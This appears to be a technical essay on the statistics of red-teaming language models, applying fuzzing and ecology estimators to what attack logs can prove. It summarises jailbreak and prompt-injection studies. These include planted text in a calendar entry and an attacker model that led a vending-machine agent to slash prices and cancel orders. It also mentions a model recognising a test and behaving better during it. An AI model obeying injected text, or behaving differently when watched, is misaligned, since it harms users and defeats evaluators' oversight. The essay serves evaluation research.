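All the diversity scores describe only failures that the search has already found. If the skewed search's target had 400 failure modes instead of four, its Vendi score, Gini–Simpson index and mode count would be the same. Friedman and Dieng present it as an advantage that the Vendi score needs no reference set, because it can be used where none exists, but without a reference set the score cannot show what is missing. Some estimators address unseen modes. According to *STADS* (2018), a statistical framework for software testing, nearly all the information about unseen modes lies in the rare kinds already found, which Gini–Simpson almost ignores.

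Sorting attacks into a fixed set of categories shows gaps, at least within those categories. An empty category may mean that the target resists that kind of attack, that the attacker is too weak to write a working one, or that the search made too few attempts.

When every attack fails, the target may be robust, the attacker may be weak, or the tester may have made too few attempts. More attempts can rule out only the last explanation. Suppose a tester starts by considering all three equally likely, and that if the problem is too few attempts, each attempt has a 2% chance of success. After 50 failed attempts, the probability of that explanation falls from 33% to 15%. After 500, it is close to zero, but a robust target and a weak attacker remain equally likely because every attempt would fail in either case.

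Changing the attacker can help show whether a low score comes from the attacker or the target. The original Jailbreak-Zero attacker left five policies below the 10% threshold. Hu and colleagues then trained it only on successes from the other nine policies, and four of the five rose above the threshold on the same target, so the low scores on those four had come from the attacker. With more than 3,000 training examples per policy, performance on the unseen policies got worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the strategies that worked on the nine.

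If no stronger attacker is available, a tester could run the same attacker on a model already known to fail in that cell. If the attacker finds no failures in that model either, the empty cell is poor evidence that the original target is robust.

Even a robust result may apply to the service around a model rather than the model itself. Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 14% of 200 harmful requests against GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 23% with low reasoning and none with medium reasoning. At medium reasoning, the service rejected most of the inputs with an error message before the model produced any output. Hu and colleagues suspect a separate safety filter. If they are right, the 0% result applies to the filtered service and is little evidence of how the model would behave without the filter.

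The record of each failed attempt can further narrow down why it failed. ASPIRE's map separates failed cells from untested ones, and He and colleagues do not treat failed attempts as proof of security. For each failure, the program records whether the agent retrieved the planted text, included it in its plan, called the harmful tool and completed the action. An attempt didn't test the agent's resistance if the agent never opened the calendar entry containing the text. The case for a robust target is stronger when the agent read the entry in every attempt and carried on with the user's task.

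## What can fuzzing statistics say about failures nobody has found?

After a long run, people who use software fuzzers, like red teams, want to know which failures they have missed. Marcel Böhme, who helped build AFLFast and Entropic, borrowed an approach from ecology. Ecologists never catch every species in a rain forest, so for decades they have used the animals they did catch to estimate what they missed.

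Böhme's framework, *STADS*, treats each generated input as one captured animal. An input's species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path it takes through the code or the bug it triggers. In red-teaming, each attempt is an animal and each failure mode is a species. Attempts that trigger no failure make up one more species, usually by far the most common.

### The Good–Turing estimate

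Good-UCB applies the Good–Turing estimate to each strategy separately, but it also works for a whole search. With f₁ modes seen exactly once in n attempts,

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

It works because one of the n attempts, chosen at random, can be treated as if it were the next attempt. That attempt shows something new if no other attempt produced its mode, which means the mode appears exactly once in the record. The chance of that is f₁/n.

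The algebra gives the same result. If mode i has probability pᵢ per attempt, then on average

f₁ / n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after n − 1 attempts, so the estimate is slightly too high after n attempts, but the difference is tiny when n is large. The derivation requires independent attempts from a fixed proposal distribution, but no assumption about how many modes exist or how rare they are.

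If a red team makes 10,000 attempts and finds 40 failure modes, 12 of them once and 4 of them twice, the estimated missing mass is 12/10,000 = 0.0012. That means about one attempt in 830 should show a new mode.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the formula with simulated code keys. After 2,000 draws from a list of 17,576 keys, 1,009 keys had appeared, 802 of them once. The estimated missing mass was 0.401, and 41.2% of the next 1,000 draws were new keys. After the first 2,000 draws, 94% of the keys were still unseen, but they accounted for only about 40% of the probability because most of them were rare, so a small missing mass doesn't mean that few modes are missing.

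The estimate is noisy when failures are scarce. On the toy target with modes A to D, about two in three runs of 1,000 attempts end with no mode seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though D is almost always still undiscovered. In most of the other runs, the estimate is 0.001, ten times D's true probability.

A run with no failures also gives an estimate of zero, so it needs a different kind of bound. Fuzzing researchers often avoid this problem by measuring code coverage, since new paths and branches keep appearing long after crashes stop. They treat a new bug as one kind of new behaviour, so the chance of any new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance of a new bug.

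### How many modes are missing?

The Chao1 formula turns the same record into an estimate of the total number of modes:

total ≥ modes seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here f₂ is the number of modes seen exactly twice. For the red team in the example, the estimated total is 40 + 12²/(2 × 4) = 58, so at least about 18 modes have not been found.

This is a lower bound because modes can be arbitrarily rare. The statistician Anne Chao, who proposed the approach in 1984, thought it unreasonable to estimate the total. *Reachable Coverage*, by Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, explains that in her view some probability always belongs to unseen species, and any amount of it could be divided among any number of them.

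The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If f₀ is the number of unseen modes, then on average and for large n, f₁² is at most 2f₀f₂. Dividing by 2f₂ gives the formula. The two sides are equal only if every mode is equally likely, which is rarely true of failures.

Two very different targets could both have produced the example's missing mass of 0.0012.

| | 18 unseen modes | 1,200 unseen modes |
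|---|---|---|
| Chance of each per attempt | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Missing mass | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| New modes expected in 10,000 more attempts | 9 | 12 |
| New modes expected in 100,000 more attempts | 18 | 114 |

Doubling the budget would barely distinguish these targets, but a run eleven times as long would. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* makes a similar argument about a program with two groups of bugs, one much rarer than the other. The record contains no sign of the rare group until the run is long enough to reach it, so predictions are unreliable beyond some run length that the tester can't know.

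Chance also affects the estimate, since the formula depends on a handful of modes. The estimate would be 52 if one of the 12 modes seen once had appeared a second time, and 64 if one of the four seen twice had appeared a third time.

Liyanage and colleagues looked directly for the maximum coverage fuzzers can reach, using week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which took more than a century of computing time in total. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of time, the curve showed any sign of levelling off for only one program. They also tested seven statistical estimators of maximum coverage. On programs where the true maximum was unknown, every estimator predicted maximums that the fuzzers later exceeded.

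A newer proposal is to wait until f₁ equals f₂ before trusting the estimate. From then on, the number of unseen kinds should be no larger than f₁. Researchers have proved this only when every kind is equally likely, and it would fail if there were a thousand kinds that each appear once in a billion attempts. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) is a plan to test the rule on artificial programs whose reachable code is known. The red team in the example has f₁ = 12 and f₂ = 4, so it would have to keep searching before it could use the rule.

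### What happens when the search learns

A *blackbox* fuzzer makes random changes to a fixed set of starting inputs. A *greybox* fuzzer expands the set with any input that reaches new code, so each discovery changes what it tries later. Most automated red-teaming is closer to greybox fuzzing, so it is also subject to adaptive bias.

The first evidence came from Böhme, who tested the estimators in *STADS* on AFL, a greybox fuzzer, with six programs and 8.2 months of total running time. The estimators' bias was reasonably low and shrank as the runs got longer.

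Three years later, however, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimated the chance of a discovery. An engineer who stopped once the estimate fell below the permitted risk might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that risk.

Suppose a fuzzer makes 9,000 attempts, and nine kinds of behaviour appear exactly once. It then finds a useful new starting input, and its next 1,000 attempts show 20 new kinds, once each. The estimate from the whole record is 29/10,000 = 0.0029, while the estimate from the last 1,000 attempts is 20/1,000 = 0.02, about seven times as high. The whole-record estimate is lower because its denominator includes the 9,000 older attempts, which are weak evidence of what the fuzzer can do now.

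*Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) summarises a proof by Liyanage and colleagues that, under assumptions they consider realistic, adaptive bias shrinks as the fuzzer generates more inputs. An engineer can't use the proof, which relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to tell when the bias is small enough to ignore. Attanayake and colleagues doubt that the decline is steady and think bias might level off or even rise again during a run.

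Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction, *reset* and *mean-local* estimators. The mean-local version of Good–Turing performed best. It had the lowest variance and almost never underestimated the true discovery probability. Liyanage acknowledges that these corrections rest on intuition and lack a full statistical justification.

The small example suggests why a local estimate would tend to be too high. It counts a kind that appears once in the latest stretch as new, even if that kind had also appeared long before. Overestimating is the safer error when deciding whether to stop testing.

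The researchers also found that the discovery probability falls along a nearly straight line when both it and the number of inputs are on logarithmic scales. For most programs, a line fitted to the first 10,000 of a billion inputs explained over 97% of the variation. In 2024, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, built a method for predicting future discoveries on a similar pattern:

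1. Take a stretch of the run short enough that the fuzzer changed little during it.
2. Shuffle the order of the results. The totals stay the same, but the stretch now resembles a run with a fixed distribution.
3. Estimate the rate of new coverage at each point in the shuffled stretch.
4. Repeat this for many overlapping stretches, fit a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic scales, and extend it.

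They compared this method with a standard formula from ecology on five programs, using 30 week-long runs of each. The new method's prediction error was at least ten times smaller than the formula's on four of the five. Its advantage was clearest for long-range predictions, up to three times the length of the run so far. It was also significantly better on three of the five programs at predicting when coverage growth would slow to a chosen rate.

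A red team could apply the same procedure to its log, but it would first have to check whether its own discoveries follow a straight line, because that pattern was observed in fuzzers.

### When one attempt shows several new things

Another error pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Good–Turing counts each new branch separately, but an input that reaches a new part of a program usually covers many new branches at once, because some branches are reachable only through others.

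*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program. After 99 inputs, four pieces of code have run exactly once. The 100th input enters a rarely visited section and raises that number to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate then jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which cannot be a probability.

Their remedy is to count inputs instead of pieces of code:

discovery probability ≈ (number of inputs that contain something seen only once) / n

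In the same example, this figure rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who waited for the estimate to fall below a threshold would waste about seven times as much time with Good–Turing. Lee and Böhme presented the work in April 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference.

The correction matters for attacks that combine several techniques, as PIMiner's do. If three texts in 1,000 attempts each contain five techniques that appear nowhere else, ordinary Good–Turing gives 15/1,000 = 0.015. Counting the texts instead of the techniques gives 3/1,000 = 0.003, which is a better estimate of the chance that the next text will contain a new technique.

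Dependence makes the standard estimate too high, while in greybox fuzzing, learning during a run makes it too low. The two errors might partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. On greybox runs, the error of Lee and Böhme's estimator was up to ten times lower than Good–Turing's, so correcting for dependence helps even when the distribution changes, though it does not remove adaptive bias.

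### A low estimate can describe a narrow attacker

All these corrections aim to measure the missing mass, which is the fuzzer's current chance of finding something new. Even a perfect measurement can mislead a red team, because the missing mass depends on the attacker as well as the target.

Suppose an attacker has found modes A and B on the toy target. The missing mass is the combined probability of the other two modes, C and D, which is 0.0021 per attempt. Training then narrows the attacker so that 95% of its attempts use a strategy that can trigger only A, while the other 5% are distributed as before. The missing mass falls to 0.000105, a twentieth of its earlier value, even though the target has not changed and C and D are as dangerous as before. If the attacker only repeated one known attack, the missing mass would be zero.

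The AutoPI experiments show the same thing on a real target. Seed refinement soon stopped finding new techniques, so its chance of finding another was evidently very small. The sweep, however, was still finding more against the same model.

Adaptive bias can also reverse direction when an attacker narrows its search. Suppose the first 1,000 attempts are broad and leave ten modes seen once, and the next 9,000 only repeat common modes. The pooled estimate of missing mass is 10/10,000 = 0.001. This is too low for the broad attacker, whose missing mass was about 0.01, and too high for the narrow attacker, whose missing mass is close to zero.

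*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) defines the estimate for ordinary software as the chance that someone else will discover a vulnerability the tester missed, provided that this person has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. The equivalent for a language model would not cover anyone who uses a different method or makes more attempts. With a missing mass of 0.0012, 100 attempts have an 11% chance of showing a new mode, but 10,000 attempts are almost certain to show one.

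An evaluator can at least make the estimate describe a fixed attacker by freezing it after the search, switching off all feedback between attempts, drawing a fresh sample and counting the modes that appear in it exactly once. Any report of what remains to be found should exclude modes already known from the search. Doing this separately with the attacker from before training and the one from after would show how much of a fall in missing mass comes from the attacker trying a narrower range of attacks.

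### Weighting by the chance of being tried

If a search tries some tests more often than others, and the tester knows by how much, a statistical correction is available. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952 for surveys that sample some people more heavily than others. Each failure counts as 1/π, where π is the probability that the search tried that test:

estimated number of failing tests = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the failures found

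For example, a search might choose from 1,000 possible tests, trying 100 of them with probability 0.9 each and the other 900 with probability 0.1 each.

| Group | Tests on the list | Tests tried | Failures found | Weight of each | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 100 | 90 | 45 | 1.11 | 50 |
| Neglected | 900 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 54 | | 140 |

The raw failure rate is 54 in 180, or 30%. The weighted estimate is 14% of the list, and most of those failures are in the neglected group. The estimate is also less certain than the raw count suggests, because three more or fewer successes among the neglected tests would change it by 30.

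The method fails for pruned branches. If a search is certain to prune a test before trying it, π is zero and the weight 1/π is undefined. The division by zero never occurs in practice, because the sum includes only observed failures. If the search was certain to skip 400 of the neglected tests, the estimate would be the same whether none or all of those 400 would fail.

A search can avoid this by making some of its choices at random and recording the probabilities. TAP, for example, could keep the nine highest-scoring of its 40 prompts and draw the tenth at random from the remaining 31. Each of those 31 would have a 1 in 31 chance of being kept, so a failure that descended from the one drawn would count 31 times in the estimate. A failure that depended on such draws in two successive rounds would count 961 times, and could dominate the estimate by itself. Random selection therefore works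 better in searches with fewer rounds.

Whether this weighting can be used also depends on the bandit rule. Thompson sampling and ε-greedy give each strategy some chance of being tried at every step. UCB chooses deterministically from earlier results, except in ties, so each strategy's probability is either one or zero, and the log lacks the probabilities that the weighting requires.

Even a carefully randomised search yields an estimate for a list of tests, not for failure modes. To weight a failure mode, the tester would need the probability that the search discovers it, which depends on how easily it is triggered. If the attacker is a language model, it is also hard to calculate the probability that it writes some text of a given kind, even though the tester can calculate the probability that it writes a particular text.

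### Comparing two teams

*Capture–recapture* does not require these probabilities. Ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many animals in a second catch have marks. Two red teams can do something similar by comparing their lists of failure modes.

Say that one team finds 30 modes and the other finds 24, with 18 in common. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30 modes, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the modes, its 24 modes imply a total of 24/0.6 = 40. In general,

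estimated total = (modes found by team 1 × modes found by team 2) / modes found by both

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 modes, so four appear to be missing.

This assumes that a mode one team finds is no more likely than any other to turn up on the second team's list. When both teams favour easy modes, they overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Here is a target with 125 modes that would produce almost exactly the same lists:

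| | Modes in total | Found by team 1 | Found by team 2 | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy modes | 25 | 22 | 20 | 17.6 |
| Hard modes | 100 | 8 | 4 | 0.3 |
| All modes | 125 | 30 | 24 | 17.9 |

The estimate is still about 40, less than a third of the true number. It is too low because the same failure modes are easy for both teams to find. Keeping the teams from sharing notes would not have helped, since they already worked independently in this example.

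The estimate can also be too high. If the teams specialise in different kinds of attack, they overlap less than chance would predict. If they describe the same failure mode differently, it may be counted as two. Failing to match two of the 18 shared modes would raise the estimate from 40 to 45.

The AutoPI experiments allow a rough check of the formula, because the taxonomy contains 34 techniques and all of them worked for at least one search. The full sweep succeeded with 31 techniques, the competing searches together succeeded with 28, and 25 techniques were common to both groups. The formula gives an estimate of 31 × 28/25 = 34.7. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because each group already covered more than 80% of the list, and broad techniques are much easier to cover than rare, specific failures.

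The teams should differ in method as much as possible to reduce their shared preference for easy modes. Microsoft's post argues that the chance of finding a bug seems to depend more on the fuzzer than on the program, and cites the common experience that a new five-line fuzzer finds bugs that a sophisticated one missed after millions of runs. It suggests that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year. This is a practitioner's judgement, not the result of a controlled experiment.

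### The price of the next discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much a larger budget helps, using nearly 300 open-source programs and more than four years of computing time. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines. Finding additional bugs in the same time took far more machines, because each new bug required multiplying their number by some factor. In most cases, a straight line relating the number of additional discoveries to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation.

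The study simulated its machines, halving the recorded times to represent twice as many. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead. Real machines would do worse, so new discoveries probably take more computing power than the study estimates.

The toy target behaves similarly, since each mode takes five to twenty times as many attempts to find as the one before.

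This pattern appears when the probabilities of failure modes are spread over many orders of magnitude, with roughly as many modes between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in the budget then lets the search find a similar number of new modes. A target with only a few modes, all fairly common, would not show this pattern, since a modest search would find them all.

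If a red team's target follows Böhme and Falk's law, a flat discovery curve is weak evidence of safety. They imagine a company that finds nothing more with 25,000 machines in a month, then finds five critical bugs with 100 times as many. Once the company fixes those, the law predicts that someone with another 100 times as many machines would find at most about five more. Under the law, a defender also gains little from a slightly larger budget, which strengthens the case for spending money on a different attacker.

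### How well does code coverage predict bug finding?

Most of these studies measure new code reached instead of new bugs found, because bugs are too rare. New code can stand in for bugs because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, but whether it is a good enough substitute depends on what you want to know.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours per run. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which software grouped into 409 apparent bugs. Two engineers then reduced those to 235 by hand.

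As a fuzzer covered more code, it found more bugs, and the correlation was very strong. But ranking fuzzers by coverage often gave a different order from ranking them by bugs found. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.38 after an hour and 0.49 after a day, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even when two fuzzers had statistically significant differences in both coverage and bugs found, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs on 10–15% of programs.

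The two findings are compatible. Every fuzzer finds more bugs as its coverage grows, which produces the strong correlation, but a fuzzer with slightly more coverage than its rivals won't necessarily find slightly more bugs.

*In Bugs We Trust*, a July 2026 paper by Madadi, Lee and colleagues, offers another explanation for the weak agreement, which is that rankings based on bugs are themselves unreliable. They split the test programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the rankings. Rankings by coverage agreed strongly between halves, but rankings by bugs agreed only weakly on the data from the 2022 study and moderately on Magma, a collection of programs designed for counting bugs.

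On the 2022 data, coverage in one half of the programs predicted how fuzzers ranked by bugs found in the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, the two predicted it about equally well. Coverage therefore looks more useful than it did in 2022, at least for choosing between fuzzers.

A red team that ranks attackers by the number of failure modes they find could run the same check by splitting its scenarios at random and seeing whether both halves give the same order. If they don't, the ranking depends as much on luck in finding a few rare failures as on any difference between attackers.

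### No branches and an unreliable judge

The comparison between fuzzing and red-teaming is weakest here, because language models have no agreed equivalent of a branch. An evaluator who used a substitute, such as sequences of tool calls, would first have to show that covering more of them correlates with finding more failures, as fuzzing researchers have done for code. A harmful reply may also follow the same sequence of tool calls as thousands of harmless ones, so a low chance of seeing a new sequence does not put an upper bound on the chance of seeing a new failure.

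Fuzzers also make far more attempts than red teams do. For one of their collections, Böhme and Falk chose only programs that could run more than 1,000 inputs per second. At that speed, a fuzzer needs about five minutes to match the 305,400 attempts of AutoPI's full sweep. Estimators that become accurate after a billion inputs may still be very noisy after the number of attempts a red team makes.

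The judge is the other weak point. Fuzzers usually rely on tools that detect specific faults, such as a program reading memory it shouldn't, whereas a red team's judge often has to interpret text. Its occasional mistakes most distort the counts of rare failure modes, on which the estimates depend.

If the judge for the red team that found 40 modes in 10,000 attempts also flagged ten harmless replies, each of which looked like a new kind of failure, its error rate would be only about 0.1%. But the number of modes seen once would rise from 12 to 22, and the estimated missing mass from 0.0012 to 0.0022. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of modes would rise from 58 to about 111 (50 + 22²/8).

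Such false alarms are fairly easy to correct because the formulas depend on so few records. In the original example, the 12 modes seen once and the four seen twice come from only 20 attempts. A person could read all 20 transcripts, remove the false alarms and merge any duplicate modes.

Failures that the judge misses are harder to deal with. If the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, that kind has a count of zero however often it occurs, and the Good–Turing estimate includes those attempts as successes for the target. This affects the estimate just as if the search had pruned that kind of failure. Running a second judge over the same transcripts would reveal some of the missed failures, and comparing the two judges' lists is a form of capture–recapture. It has the same weakness as comparing two teams, since both judges may miss the same subtle failures.

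## What coverage claims can a red-team report support?

The same red-team log can support claims of very different strength. The table lists five claims, ordered from the easiest to support to one that testing alone cannot support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A failure exists | One success that a person can check and reproduce |
| A named attacker succeeds at a given rate within a given budget | Counts of attempts and successes, the stopping rule and the judge's error rates |
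| Every cell of a named partition received enough attempts to reveal failures above a stated rate | A minimum number of attempts in each cell, from an attacker able to write that kind of test |
| The failure rate under a stated input distribution is below a bound | A random sample from that distribution |
| No failures exist | Something other than testing |

One successful attack is enough to show that a failure exists, regardless of how the search found it or how often it succeeds. Wallace and colleagues tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the live agent cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

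The main risk in claiming that a model can produce a harmful output is a false alarm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false positive. If ε is 2%, the odds rise 50-fold. A test that finds no failures barely changes the odds, because a model that fails very rarely would usually pass too.

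### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each measurement must be accurate.

They give an example that breaks the first condition. A study reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival, GCG. The study sampled 392 replies to each request with its own method and kept the one scored most harmful, but sampled only one reply with GCG. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages are weak evidence of which method is better.

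A report's claims also depend on which requests were tested. One evaluation reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) tested eight evaluators on identical replies. The choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The experiment used only two models, two attacks and one set of English prompts, but that is enough to show that the ranking can reverse.

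Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a harmful reply, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt. If one harmful reply was enough to flag a prompt, between four and 20 of the 1,640 replies were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The card doesn't give the rate per reply, which is more relevant because users receive replies.

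### What can a test with no failures rule out?

Suppose each attempt fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 3,000 clean attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A system with that failure rate would fail about 10,000 times in 10 million uses. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't exclude 10,000.

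Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time. After 520 clean attempts, the size of the AdvBench collection, the odds that the higher rate is correct fall by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same number of clean attempts cuts the odds by only 23%. When the lower rate is half the higher one, cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean attempts if the higher rate is 1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%.

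### How many attempts does each cell need?

The same formula gives the number of attempts needed to detect a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299 (rounded up)

For the 34 techniques in AutoPI's taxonomy, this requires 34 × 299 = 10,166 attempts, about 3% of the number used in AutoPI's full sweep. A coverage claim at this level is therefore feasible.

The coverage claim is also weaker than it looks. If all 34 techniques worked exactly 1% of the time, each would have a 5% chance of being missed, and the test would have an 83% chance of missing at least one. For a 95% chance of finding all 34, a tester would need 647 attempts per technique, or 21,998 in total.

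The cells may also be too large. A technique might work 1% of the time on average because it always works in one scenario out of 100. Detecting a 1% success rate for each technique in each of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios would take about 9.6 million attempts. When no attack succeeds in a scenario, AutoPI's full sweep makes about 16 attempts per technique, which is enough to rule out only average success rates above about 17%.

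These counts also assume that the attacker can write each kind of test. A low Good–Turing estimate doesn't replace the counts, because an attacker that writes only a few kinds of test can also produce a low estimate.

### What if the attempts are correlated?

Both figures assume independent attempts, but attempts in the same group, such as one scenario or rewordings of one template, tend to succeed or fail together. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 for independent attempts and 1 if every attempt in a group has the same outcome. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate and ρ determines how widely those rates vary.

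The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If Anthropic made ten attempts per scenario, as it did when testing Claude Sonnet 5, then none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. The table shows what that result would establish, and how many attempts a tester would need to detect a 1% failure rate when attempts come in groups of ten.

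| Correlation within a scenario | 95% bound after 1,290 clean attempts | Attempts per cell to detect a 1% rate | Attempts for 34 techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23% | 299 | 10,166 |
| 0.1 | 0.33% | 430 | 14,620 |
| 0.5 | 0.79% | 1,030 | 35,020 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2,990 | 101,660 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for this test, because the same statistical model fits the earlier result for Claude Opus 4.8 with ρ at about 0.5. In that result, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and in 81 of the 129 scenarios. The correlation could be different for an AI model that almost never fails.

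A quicker method divides the number of attempts by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per group. With 25 attempts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. Kaur treats this method as a rough guide. For groups of ten at ρ = 0.1, the method requires about 570 attempts per cell, more than the 430 in the table.

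An adaptive search needs a different unit. If a tester makes 100 attempts and bases each one on the results so far, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Another trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared memory. If the 3,000 clean attempts were really 30 such campaigns, the upper bound on the chance that the next campaign succeeds would be 9.5%.

This doesn't make adaptive campaigns less informative, because each one can be a much harder test. Kaur imagines a procedure that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the procedure still breaks 90% of unsafe models but also breaks 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns divide the odds by only about eight. A high success rate therefore doesn't make an attacker good at distinguishing unsafe models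 from acceptable ones.

To measure the 90%, a tester needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure exposes the weakness. The 10% is harder to measure because someone has to decide which models are acceptable. If a model recognised the test and behaved better during it, the clean result would be weaker evidence than either figure implies.

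### Does the bound apply to real users?

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution the tests came from. An attack that one user in ten would try may be very unlikely to appear in the tests, and if so, finding no failures is almost no evidence that the model resists it.

Kaur compared two common benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This is expected of a collection of attacks, and the prompts may still resemble what real attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

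To estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, a developer can sample real traffic. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the estimates with real traffic, they were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer categories.

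Users' conversations are the right kind of evidence for a claim about the failure rate in use, though OpenAI left out those with images and those from users who had not agreed to share data. Rare failures require a large sample. At a failure rate of 8.6 in 100,000, a tester needs about 290,000 replies to see 25 failures, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. These conversations also provide little information about determined attackers, who write very few of them.

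### Why can't testing show that no failures exist?

If a tester makes n attempts and sees no failures, a failure rate below 3/n is still compatible with the result, however large n is. Testers can't try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10¹⁰⁰ texts of only 20 fragments. Even if they could, checking one reply to each input would not rule out failures, because the model draws its replies at random.

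Kaur calculates that if the higher of the two candidate failure rates is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 attempts without a failure can't halve the odds that it is the true rate. Testing stops being useful in practice at that point, so Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

A report can instead base a coverage claim on a design that makes a kind of failure impossible. Damianakis and Psounis note that some agent systems, such as CaMeL, resist injected text by construction, so rewriting the injection cannot test them. The claim then depends on an argument about the design and its assumptions, though tests can still reveal mistakes in the implementation.

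### Can a small test predict a much larger one?

A developer may test a thousand inputs and then serve billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for predicting failures too rare to appear in the test:

1. Draw a random sample of queries.
2. For each query, measure its *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This is often tiny but not zero.
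3. Convert the ten highest probabilities to scores, −ln(−ln p).
4. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and extend it.

The line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

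Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

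They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a red-team budget on many queries written by a cheap attacker or fewer written by an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. This accuracy is useful but not high enough to justify dropping the other attacker completely.

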